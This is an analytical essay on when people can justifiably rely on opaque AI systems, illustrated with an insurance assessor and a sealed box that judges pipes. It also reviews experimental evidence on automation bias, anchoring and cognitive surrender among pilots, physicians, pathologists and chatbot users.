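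Hardwig also said that a chain of people who vouch for one another must end with someone who has the evidence. The physics paper met this condition because somebody had made each measurement. If the assessor asks why the system classed a family's burst pipe as a slow leak, however, the chain ends with the supplier's engineers, who know how often the system has been right in tests but haven't looked at the pipe. Hardwig's argument shows that the person who signs need not be able to redo or check the work, but it doesn't cover work that no person did.

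It also matters that the people at the end of the chain judge for themselves. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that experts should aim to do this, even if everyone else should defer to them. If an auditor accepts the system's answer whenever she is unsure, her agreement gives the assessor little additional reason to trust the system.

### Relying on a record

Durán and Formanek propose relying on a tested record instead of on the person with the evidence. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, a researcher has good reason to believe a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it produces trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A good cup from a bad espresso machine is just luck, but a reliable machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow,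 and the drinker doesn't need to know how either machine works.

Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. Engineers can verify that the program solves its equations accurately, which is where the analysis of Sleipner A went wrong. They can also validate it by comparing its results with measurements, and look at how earlier uses of the same techniques turned out. Finally, experts can judge whether the assumptions and results are plausible, though Durán and Formanek consider this rather weak evidence on its own.

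The remaining source of support is agreement between models that work differently. Marco Ajelli and colleagues simulated a flu-like epidemic in Italy twice, once by following individuals and once by following whole local populations. The epidemic peaked at nearly the same time in both simulations, but the share of people affected was 5–10% larger in the one that followed populations. The agreement on timing makes it less likely that the predicted peak was a quirk of one model. But both simulations used the same starting conditions, so an error in those could have made both results wrong.

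Ordinary reliabilism requires only that a process be reliable, whether or not anyone knows that it is. This would not help the assessor much, because she cannot defend a refusal by citing a fact she doesn't know. Durán and Formanek therefore also expect researchers to have reasons for trusting their tests. Those reasons may depend on further tests, and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where the chain of tests ends. Durán has since extended the view to algorithms in general, which would include the assessor's system.

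The second premise looks weak in light of this, since last year's audit seems to give the assessor some reason to expect the next decision to be right. But the auditors could count the system's mistakes only because they had worked out the right answers by hand. Establishing a system's track record requires an independent way to check its decisions, at least for a sample of cases.

Sometimes later events show whether a result was right. According to an essay on opaque software in Eurozine, people can see today whether yesterday's weather forecast was right. But the outcome of a refused insurance claim doesn't show whether the refusal was correct, because the family goes without a kitchen either way. Someone who understands policies and pipes has to work that out, and the insurer has less reason to employ her as the system improves.

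*Intellectual Debt*, by the legal scholar Zittrain (2022), gives an example of people dropping out in this way. Computers were once bad at recognising what was in photographs, so the computer scientist Luis von Ahn invented an online game in which people labelled photographs for free. Google bought the game, but its image-recognition system later became so good that the company no longer needed the players. Zittrain warns that as people stop making such judgements, there is no easy way to keep validating a system's answers.

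Even a well-founded record may not carry over to new kinds of case. Durán and Formanek accept that a technique with a history of success in one field may be unreliable in another. Zittrain describes how MIT students in 2018 altered the pixels of a cat photograph so slightly that it looked unchanged, but Google's system classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. Newer systems may resist the same trick. But the older system was very accurate on ordinary photographs, and that accuracy did not show how it would handle a picture designed to fool it. A claims system could meet unfamiliar cases without anyone trying to fool it, for example if plumbers start using a new plastic pipe that splits in an unusual way.

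### Trust and intellectual debt

A good record may also be no substitute for a person scientists can trust. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, objects that Durán and Formanek don't distinguish trust from reliance. A scientist who fakes data betrays the colleagues who trusted her, in a way that a rope that snaps does not betray the climber who relied on it. Scientists need this stronger kind of trust because they cannot check everything their colleagues do, and they can trust only someone who can be held responsible.

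Older opaque instruments fit this picture. A biologist who doesn't understand her microscope can trust its designers because they understand it. Koskinen argues that nobody understands the workings of an essentially opaque AI system well enough to take full, informed responsibility for them.

One reply is that human minds are opaque too. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people demand more transparency from automated decision-making than human decision-makers could provide. Koskinen answers that science doesn't accept what goes on in a researcher's head as a justification. The researcher has to give public reasons that others can examine, and these need not resemble the thinking that led to the claim. Koskinen therefore doesn't object to scientists getting a hypothesis from an opaque system and justifying it separately, but she worries about results that have no such justification.

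She also concedes that outside science, people accept decisions that rest on someone's private judgement. Insurance is probably one of those areas, since a family might accept an experienced assessor's view that a stain looks old. That weakens her argument about insurance claims. Even in science, it isn't clear that the responsible person has to understand every step. A supplier's engineers can take responsibility for which cases they tested, how they determined the right answers and whether they reported the failures. If they lied about any of this, they would have betrayed the assessor in the way Koskinen has in mind. Whether that is enough for a family the system has harmed is a separate question about accountability.

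Medicine has long done something similar by using drugs that nobody can explain. Regulators approved modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, on the basis of trials, although its leaflet states that nobody knows how it works. Zittrain calls it "intellectual debt" when people use an answer now and hope to find the explanation later. Aspirin dates from 1897, but nobody explained how it works until 1995. Zittrain thinks this kind of debt is often worthwhile, and that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism was unknown.

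He worries about what happens as they pile up, because systems that work well separately can go wrong together. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen learned that the cheapest copy on Amazon of an ordinary used book about flies cost more than $1.7 million. One seller was setting its price at 99.83% of a rival's, and the rival was setting its own at 127.059% of the first seller's, so each round raised the price by about 27%. At that rate, a $50 book would reach $1.7 million in about 44 rounds. Either rule would have seemed sensible in a test against a seller with a fixed price.

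Something similar could happen to the assessor if builders began using AI to write invoices that suited the insurer's system, and last year's audit wouldn't cover that. Zittrain proposes a collective "balance sheet" that records where people depend on unexplained answers. He also suggests that once the public uses hidden data and algorithms widely enough, academics should get access to them and look for explanations where the debt is most precarious. None of this supports refusing to sign as a general rule.

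### Systems that no one ever understood

People depended on computer systems that nobody understood long before modern AI. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum devoted a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* to "incomprehensible programs". As the Eurozine essay recounts, he described large systems that teams had built over many years. By the time such a system came into use, most of the original programmers had moved on, and no small team could understand its inner workings. Nobody knew the rules behind its decisions any more, and the rules became almost impossible to change because any substantial alteration might stop the whole system from working.

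These systems were tiny by later standards. In 1987 Weizenbaum gave the example of Globus, a simulation of the world economy that he doubted anyone could ever properly understand. It had about 10,000 lines of code, a fifth as many as the average iPhone app in 2013. Rosenberg (1980) had already written a master's thesis on the problem at MIT, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*.

In a February 2026 essay, whose conclusion Tanglao (2026) reposted, the software engineer Lorin Hochstein writes that telephone networks have so many layers in so many places that no one person can understand the whole. He expects AI to make this worse, but thinks people have long been in this situation. The Eurozine essay goes further and argues against holding software to stricter standards than other things people use without fully understanding, such as general anaesthetics.

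This history defeats any version of the second premise that requires someone to understand the whole system. In Surfing Complexity's *Synthesis is harder than analysis*, Hochstein describes how engineers respond when a large system fails in a way that no single component explains. People who each know one part work out together how the parts interact, which is difficult but possible because somebody understands each part. By contrast, the engineers who train an AI model know how they built it but usually can't pool their knowledge to explain why it refused a particular claim. The difference isn't absolute, since Weizenbaum's programmers had often left and taken their knowledge with them, and researchers can now trace some simple computations inside a model.

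It also matters how easily people can judge the result. A caller can tell whether a phone call has gone through, and a surgeon can tell whether the patient is asleep. AI systems now write diagnoses, legal arguments and refusals, which are much harder for the people who receive them to judge. Experts who did this work themselves used to provide the standard, but if a system takes over the work, there may eventually be no such experts left.

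### The sealed box

Suppose an insurer owns a sealed box that nobody can open. It examines a photograph of a broken pipe and reports whether the pipe burst suddenly or leaked slowly. Every year for ten years, a surveyor has cut open 300 of the pipes and reached her own verdict before seeing the box's answer. The box has been right every time. She is the last person who can tell from the cut metal how a pipe failed, and she is about to retire. Just after she leaves, the box reports that a family's pipe leaked slowly, which their policy doesn't cover. Should the insurer's assessor refuse the claim?

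The surveyor tested 3,000 answers and found no mistakes. If the box were wrong once in every 1,000 cases, it would have only about a 5% chance of passing all those tests (0.999^3,000). Its true error rate on such pipes is therefore probably lower than one in 1,000. Neither the box nor this evidence changes over the weekend, so if it was reasonable to rely on the box on Friday, it is still reasonable on Monday, when nobody can redo or check the answer. The second premise is therefore false as it stands.

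On Friday the assessor could have asked the surveyor to cut open this particular pipe, and losing that option is a real loss to a family who disputes the refusal. But the insurer handled many thousands of pipes that the surveyor never touched, and for those the assessor was already relying on the record.

Ten years later, most homes have plastic pipes. The box's record is still 3,000 out of 3,000, but all those pipes were copper. The box might still be faultless or it might be wrong half the time, and the assessor's letters would look the same either way. At some point she lost her good reason for signing, and nothing happened to alert her. The record also had gaps from the beginning. If one copper pipe in 10,000 breaks in some unusual way, there is about a 74% chance that the surveyor never tested the box on one.

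The surveyor could leave the insurer 500 photographs with her verdicts. The insurer could run them through the box each year to check whether it had developed a fault, but this wouldn't show whether the box could judge plastic pipes accurately. If the box instead predicted which pipes would burst within a year, her retirement would matter much less, because the insurer could still check the predictions against which pipes burst.

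The second premise holds in a weaker form. A person has good reason to accept a result only if somebody has had an independent way to tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones on similar cases, recently enough that neither the system nor the cases have changed much since. The person who signs for the result need not have done this checking, and nobody need have tested this particular result. How good the record of such checks must be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The weaker premise supports only the narrower conclusion that nobody should sign for the results of a system whose record is missing or out of date.

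The insurer could keep its record current by having the surveyor train a successor before she leaves, though it would then be paying a salary for a skill that the box seems to have made unnecessary. If it doesn't, the assessor can reasonably keep signing refusals for copper pipes for a while, but she should stop when the first case involving plastic pipes arrives.

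## Automation bias and how it is measured

Automation bias means giving a system's output more weight than the evidence warrants. An assessor can have good reason to rely on a system and still rely on it too much. If a sealed box has been right about thousands of copper pipes, she should normally believe its result for the next one. But if the family's file contains a video of the pipe bursting, and the box's result contradicts it, she should believe the video. To judge whether she is biased, we need to know what other evidence she had, as well as whether she agreed with the box.

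Complacency means monitoring or checking a system less than its known error rate and the stakes call for. An assessor who refuses a family a new kitchen without opening the file is complacent, whereas one who opens it, watches the video and still signs the refusal because she assumes the system is right shows automation bias. One often leads to the other, since someone who overrates a system sees little point in checking it.

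Justified reliance means following a system because this gives better results than the available alternatives. It can look exactly like complacency. An assessor who pays £60 claims unread is justified if reading them would cost more than the mistakes do, but a colleague who does the same with £60,000 claims probably isn't.

The opposite fault is ignoring good advice. An assessor who distrusts computers might replace every proposed figure with her own, even though hers are usually worse. Because she never adopts the system's mistakes, she would get a perfect score in a study that counted only those, even though families received the wrong amounts.

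### The early experiments

In 1996, Skitka and her fellow psychologist Kathleen Mosier defined automation bias as using automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching vigilantly for information. By that definition, the assessor who pays £60 claims unread is biased, even if the shortcut is sensible. The definition suits pilots better, because they can usually glance at another instrument with almost no effort. Skitka's group thought that automated cues made people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about what they had, according to a passage quoted in *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine.

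The students in Skitka's flight experiment had little at stake, so Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also tested professional pilots in a simulator. A display showed an engine fire warning while the other indicators showed a healthy engine. Almost every pilot shut the engine down. About two-thirds of them later remembered seeing another sign of fire, although there had been none.

In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues studied complacency by having people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system looked after the engine gauges. Sometimes the system failed to correct a fault. People caught about a third of these failures when the system's reliability stayed the same, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. People who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the failures, which suggests that the failures were easy to see and that the other participants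 were looking elsewhere.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missing a fault doesn't prove anyone was complacent. Someone with several instruments to watch should look least often at the one that seldom goes wrong, and even the best schedule of glances will miss some faults. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked, given the error rate and the consequences of a miss, and then show that they looked less often.

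In 2010, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought the two lines of research together, arguing that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. Both experts and novices were susceptible, and neither practice nor instructions reliably removed the problem. They also noted that people sometimes look directly at a contradictory reading without taking it in. Eye tracking would record these people as having checked the reading.

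### Thirty errors in a thousand claims

Suppose the assessor has a weaker system than usual that gets 100 of this month's 1,000 claims wrong, and that researchers somehow know how she would have decided every claim without it.

| | Right without the system | Right with the system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 claims the system gets wrong | 50 | 20 | −30 |
| 900 claims the system gets right | 650 | 870 | +220 |
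| All 1,000 claims | 700 | 890 | +190 |

Suppose a claims assessor decides 100 claims on which the system is wrong, and gets 80 of them wrong. She would have got 50 wrong without the system, so its advice caused 30 of her errors. A measure of automation bias has to isolate those 30. An auditor who read only her finished letters couldn't do this, because an error caused by the advice looks the same as one she would have made anyway. He might count all 80 as cases of following bad advice and conclude that she was badly biased.

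One way to isolate the errors caused by automation bias is to have a claims reviewer decide each claim before she sees the system's proposal, then count how often a wrong proposal changes a right answer. But this changes her job, because she now has to think about every claim first. Another way is to randomly assign claims to be decided with or without the system. This keeps her normal routine but measures only the net effect. If wrong proposals spoiled 35 right answers but also made her look again and correct five wrong ones, the comparison would show 30 additional errors.

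The error rate also depends on which decisions are used as the denominator. Her 30 errors are 3% of all her decisions, 30% of the claims the system got wrong, and 60% of the 50 claims that the system got wrong but she had first judged correctly. Two studies could therefore report rates of 3% and 60% for people who behaved identically.

Even these 30 errors are not necessarily all due to bias. Working alone, she would be right on 50 claims where the system is wrong, and wrong on 250 where the system is right. So when they disagree and one of them is right, it is the system five times out of six. If she knew nothing more about a claim than that, she should accept the system's answer. Always doing so would lose her all 50 and gain her all 250, giving 900 right decisions, ten more than she managed. By this count, resisting the system did slightly more harm than good, since she kept 20 right answers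 but rejected 30 correct proposals.

But she often does know more. If a plumber's note in the file contradicts the proposal, the odds for that claim are no longer five to one against her. Some of the 30 errors will be automation bias in the strict sense, where she had evidence like this and followed the system anyway. In others, the file contained no sign of a problem, and it was reasonable to accept the proposal even though it was wrong. To measure the first kind, somebody has to go back and judge what she should have concluded from each file, because a record of right and wrong answers doesn't distinguish the two.

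Figures from real practice rarely include how well people would have done without the computer. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and one patient in ten received unnecessary drugs. This was real harm, but the figures don't show how many of the electrocardiograms the clinicians would have read correctly on their own.

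A study of breast screening came closer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes how ten readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to flag, the typical reader found 71% unaided but only 39% with the AI. Because the same readers examined the same images both ways, the 32-point loss corresponds to the assessor's 30 claims, except that the readers' errors were errors of omission. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included unusually many AI errors.

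### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. They should have been on their guard, because their 20 hours of training had included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions, or vignettes. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

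The researchers chose 22 of the physicians at random and planted serious errors in the ChatGPT recommendations they saw for three of the six cases. The other 22 saw ChatGPT's original recommendations. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the physicians had to give three possible diagnoses for each case, the findings for and against each one, their top choice and up to three next steps. The markers who scored the answers didn't know which group each physician was in.

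Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, and the data were compatible with a gap of about 8 to 20 points. For the top choice alone, the two groups scored 90.5% and 76.1%, respectively.

These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians with flawed advice scored about 62% on the remaining three, about 23 points below the other group. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the errors.

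The planted errors clearly made the physicians' answers worse, but the trial can't measure how much worse they were than answers given without any AI, because both groups had it. For example, on the 100 claims the system gets wrong, the assessor gets 20 right with its proposals and would have got 50 right by herself. Suppose someone corrected those proposals and she then got 97 right, much as she does on other claims. The difference between good and bad advice would be 77 claims, but only 30 of those are harm from the bad advice. The other 47 are the help that good advice would have given her.

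An earlier trial by the same team did include doctors without AI. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, trained physicians scored 42.6% with conventional resources and 71.4% when they could also use a language model. The 73.3% scored in the later trial, with deliberate errors in half the advice, is high by comparison. This suggests that much of the gap in that trial came from losing the help of correct advice. But the trials involved different groups of physicians, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

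The later trial also does not show that training is useless. Sánchez points out that every participant had been trained, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The physicians might have done even worse without the training.

In a well-known experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped, but this comparison, too, is between good and bad advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated those 12 images alone.

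The bias may also not be specific to automation. Sánchez describes another experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. An assessor who adopts a system's mistakes might adopt a confident colleague's just as readily, but a colleague would be unlikely to influence as many decisions as a system that advises her on 1,000 claims a month.

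### Anchoring in pathology

When a judgement is an amount rather than a yes-or-no answer, people can move part of the way towards a system's figure. Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to an initial piece of information, such as a number on a screen. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured anchoring separately from automation bias, using a routine pathology task.

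Twenty-eight experts, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task on the same images with an AI's estimates displayed. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI's estimates, including the errors, came from a working system. They were very accurate on about half of the images and considerably off on the others.

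The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, because one kind of genetic test is unreliable when the percentage of tumour cells is lower than that. They recorded automation bias when an expert was on the correct side alone and moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Suppose the true figure is 20%. An expert who first answers 22%, sees 40% from the AI and settles on 31% counts as a case of automation bias. Another expert who first answers 12%, sees 34% and settles on 23% has also moved halfway to the AI's estimate, but she isn't counted because she is still below 25%, and her final answer is closer to the truth than her first.

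This happened in 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%. In 29 others, the AI moved an expert from the wrong side of the threshold to the correct one, so it introduced slightly more threshold errors than it corrected. But the experts' average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. Whether the AI helped therefore depends on whether a patient needs an accurate percentage or only a correct answer about the threshold.

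The 7% is a share of all decisions, like the assessor's 3%. The share of right answers lost when the AI was wrong must be higher, since the AI was often right and the experts were sometimes wrong initially. But some of the 38 may have nothing to do with the AI. Pathologists' estimates vary a good deal on this task, and one who estimates 24% one week may well estimate 27% two weeks later. No group did both rounds without AI, so the study can't separate this variation from the AI's influence.

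To measure anchoring, researchers often use the "weight of advice", which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance she could have moved:

weight = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If the assessor prices a kitchen at £4,000, sees a proposal of £5,000 and settles on £4,500, the weight is 500 ÷ 1,000, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the proposal, and 1 means she adopted it. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of this measure and got an average of 0.51. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the experts' first answers had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimates had a weight of 0.44.

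The AI influenced the experts, but a weight near one half isn't obviously a bias. If two equally good judges make independent errors, the average of their estimates is usually better than either one, and people tend to move only about 30% of the way toward someone else's advice. More worryingly, the experts still moved toward the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, though less strongly. Ideally they would have given the AI a high weight on the images where it was accurate and almost none on the rest, but they did so only in part.

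Time pressure had a mixed effect. With the countdown, the AI's weight in the model rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and a separate test also found greater reliance. But the number of right answers overturned was 19 both with and without the countdown. Those mistakes were larger under pressure, averaging 27.8 points from the truth compared with 19.4, but this difference could easily be due to chance because there were few cases and the errors varied widely within each set. The ten-second countdown also differs from the time pressure pathologists face at work, which comes from a pile of samples.

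### When the person is the weaker judge

In most of these experiments, the person knows enough to correct the system fairly often. That was not true of generalist physicians in Microsoft's October 2026 study in *Science*, which used 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Microsoft's system scored 83% on these cases, and the physicians scored 36%. Physicians who worked without reference materials scored 22%, according to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026).

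*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the doctor or AI starts with a short description of the case and decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case answers each request. Most of the advantage came from the underlying AI model. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 scored 78.9% with a short prompt and no simulated panel.

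In 100 such cases, assuming for simplicity that the physician's mistakes and the system's are unrelated, the system would be right and the physician wrong in about 53, and the reverse would be true in about six. A physician who always deferred to the system would gain 53 correct diagnoses and lose six. If she tried to be sceptical and overrode the system in ten of the 59 disagreements, chosen at random, she would be wrong in about nine of them, so telling her to trust her own judgement more would harm patients.

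The physician can still over-rely on such a system, because she can use evidence about a particular case that the calculation ignores when it treats all disagreements alike. Suppose the system's diagnosis depends on the patient never having taken a certain drug, and the patient has just told her that he took it last month. Her overall score of 36% has no bearing on whether he took it. She over-relies if she accepts the diagnosis anyway. She also over-relies if he hasn't mentioned the drug and she doesn't ask, when asking would take ten seconds. For a judge much weaker than the system, over-reliance means failing to use evidence that would show the system to be wrong in a particular case. There may be only a few such cases in 100, but a physician who overrides the system only in those will be more accurate than either she or the system would be alone.

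Whether reliance is justified also depends on the alternatives. UA.News notes that specialists or medical teams usually handle cases this hard, and the study didn't include them. A generalist may be right to follow the system when working alone at night, but should perhaps ask a specialist first if one is available.

The study's emergency cases, on which the system led by 80% to 47%, came from 325 hospital admissions. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* points out that the researchers selected cases with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. When a file didn't contain the answer to a question, the model could make one up. Clinicians reviewed 71 cases from the wider collection and corrected the official diagnosis in 13. Such errors affect any measure of over-reliance, because a doctor who rightly rejects the system's answer will look wrong if the answer key agrees with the system.

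None of this is likely to account for a gap of more than 30 points, and other work is consistent with such a gap. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes experiments at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center that included the records of real emergency patients. In them, an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors. In one case, the model correctly flagged lupus, an autoimmune disease, as the suspected cause of a patient's heart inflammation.

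There is also evidence that doctors fail to benefit from good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed complex vignettes with or without GPT-4. Those who had it scored 76% and those who didn't scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In the earlier trial in Pakistan, the language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. Neither trial established the reason for the gap, and some physicians may have prompted the model badly rather than rejected its advice. But a hospital that measured only how often its doctors adopted wrong advice would miss the loss from unused good advice, which may be larger.

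### Artificial errors and written patients

Researchers plant errors because waiting for natural ones takes too long. The assessor's usual system is wrong on 2% of claims. To detect a fall from 50% to 20% in her accuracy on the claims it gets wrong, an insurer would need roughly 40 such claims that she assessed with the system's proposal and 40 that she assessed without it. To find those 80, the insurer would have to collect about 4,000 claims and rework them all by hand. Qazi's team could give 22 physicians three errors each in an afternoon. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used a newer model but again planted errors in three of its six vignettes.

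An error rate of 50%, or the 30% in the mammogram experiment, exaggerates the total harm because people have far more chances to go wrong. If the assessor lost 60% of her right answers when a proposal was wrong, as she did with the weaker system, she would lose about six a month with her usual system instead of 30. But a high error rate may also make people suspicious, and someone who has seen only sound proposals for weeks could be easier to mislead. In the worst case, the assessor would lose all ten of the right answers she would otherwise give each month when her usual system is wrong.

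Planted errors may also differ from the errors real systems make. Real systems tend to fail on difficult cases, where the person may not know the right answer either and so can't be led away from it. A researcher can plant an error in an easy case, which the doctor would have gotten right alone. This makes bias easier to detect but is weak evidence of how often it would occur in practice. The pathology study avoided this problem by using an AI's own mistakes.

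A vignette leaves out much of what a doctor would use to catch an error. She can't examine the patient again or see whether he is better in the morning. She also has no other patients waiting, and nobody suffers if she is wrong, so it's hard to say whether vignettes make doctors look more or less biased.

Trials with real patients avoid these difficulties, but they measure overall performance rather than automation bias. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, described by Sánchez, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. These results are strong evidence for using the AI, but they don't show how many cancers radiologists overlooked because the AI hadn't flagged them, which is the kind of loss that the small British study measured.

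High error rates also occur outside experiments. Hundreds of American hospitals installed a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before it had been independently evaluated. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not easily tell how unreliable the system was.

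## Why people accept answers they have not checked

People can adopt a system's mistakes for several reasons, and measuring how often they do it does not explain why. An assessor who signs a wrong refusal without reading the file may have stopped checking because the system is usually right. She may have found its two-line explanation convincing, felt sure once she had an answer in front of her, or taken its agreement with her first guess as proof. Or she may know that her manager dislikes overrides. Several of these causes can act at once, and they need different remedies, since a warning on the screen won't help someone whose bonus depends on agreeing with the system.

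### Attention drifts away from what usually works

In Parasuraman's engine-gauge experiment, people missed most failures of a system that was steadily reliable. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* argues that firms face the same problem with AI. They want employees to use an algorithm's recommendations but stay alert enough to override bad ones. However, the better the algorithm gets, the less an employee gains by paying attention.

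Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications for mathematical ability. According to a summary by the management scholar Ethan Mollick, recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or no AI. Collins (2024) quotes and questions this summary in *Human-AI collaboration*, and asks whether the human and AI might do better together if the human were disengaged.

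When people stop checking a system because it has improved, whether more or fewer errors get through depends on how much it has improved. Suppose an insurer's old system gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong and an attentive assessor catches half of the mistakes, so 50 wrong letters go out. If a new system gets 60 wrong and she stops reading, 60 wrong letters go out. If it gets only 20 wrong, 20 go out, which is 30 fewer than before.

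People may also choose not to check. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) uses a formal model to show that if overriding an AI takes effort, a person can rationally defer to it even when she knows her own answer is more likely to be right. If that is the whole explanation, paying people for accuracy should make them check much more carefully.

### Fluent text seems true

People partly judge whether a statement is true by how easily they take it in. In 1999 the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz found that people were slightly more likely to believe a statement printed in a colour that was easy to read. Language models write prose that is easy to read, whether or not it is correct.

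Al Bayan's *لماذا يثق الناس في أخطاء الذكاء الاصطناعي أكثر من صدق الأطباء؟* describes a study in which 300 people rated medical answers written by doctors or an AI. They rated the AI's answers as more accurate and trustworthy, and they were willing to follow even inaccurate ones. They didn't know who had written each answer, so respect for computers can't explain their ratings. But the AI's answers may have been longer or more detailed, as well as more fluent. 24 Канал's *ChatGPT та Claude можуть послаблювати критичне мислення, виявило дослідження MIT* describes another study, in which 67 people judged whether news headlines and images were real. Some who used a more directive chatbot agreed with it because it sounded competent.

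A confident tone can also make people less willing to accept an answer. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people gave their own ratings after an AI had judged whether someone was being deceptive. In the low-accuracy condition, their ratings differed from the AI's by about 6 points on average when it leaned only barely towards deception, and by almost 40 points when it was very confident of deception. Some of this increase occurs because an extreme verdict leaves more room to disagree. But the difference was only about 23 points when the AI was very confident that someone was truthful, so people seem to have been especially reluctant to accept an accusation.

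Whether people accept an AI's answer may depend more on how capable they think it is than on how well it writes. MIT Sloan's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* (2025) describes a review of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. People tended to prefer AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for a personal touch. Otherwise, they preferred a human. On this account, an assessor accepts an AI's price for a kitchen because she thinks computers are good at pricing, even if the reason given is badly worded. An insurer could test this by giving assessors the same proposals with either polished or clumsy reasons.

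### Three experiments on cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied what people do when a chatbot offers an answer that may be wrong. They used seven questions from a test designed to tempt people into a quick mistake. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents.

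Participants with AI could consult GPT-4o as much as they liked and were free to ignore it. On each question, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, with 359 participants, those without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with it got 71.0% right when it was accurate, a gain of 25 percentage points, and 31.5% right when it was faulty, a loss of about 14 points (15 in the paper's summary).

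People consulted the chatbot on only slightly more than half of the questions. If it had no effect on the rest, its effect on the questions where they consulted it must have been nearly twice the average across all questions, with a gain of about 46 points and a loss of about 27.

People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. The chatbot caused only some of these errors, because the wrong answer was the tempting one and people without the chatbot got more than half of the questions wrong. The harm is the number of errors beyond those people would have made alone. By the same measure, the system caused only 30 of the assessor's 80 errors on bad proposals.

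#### Time pressure, money and feedback

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per question. The time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on a question without the chatbot and from 51.9% to 38.9% on questions with it. But people with the time limit did not consult the chatbot more often, and they followed its wrong answers at about the same rate as people without one (72%, compared with 75%). An accurate chatbot made up for much of the lost accuracy. Frequent users under time pressure got 71.3% of questions right when the chatbot was accurate and 12.1% when it was faulty.

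In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers, compared with 20% for the other participants. They also accepted slightly more of the right ones, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

Participants given money and feedback still followed more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers. Their accuracy was 64.2% on a question without the chatbot and 45.5% on questions where the chatbot was faulty, a loss of almost 19 points. For the other participants, accuracy fell from 42.4% to 30.7%, or about 12 points. Money and feedback improved accuracy both with and without the chatbot, but did not reduce the loss from bad advice. Each person answered only one question without the chatbot, so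 these comparisons are rough.

Laziness is therefore at most part of the explanation. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback, which gave people a chance to notice that the chatbot was wrong about half the time. The assessor seldom gets such feedback.

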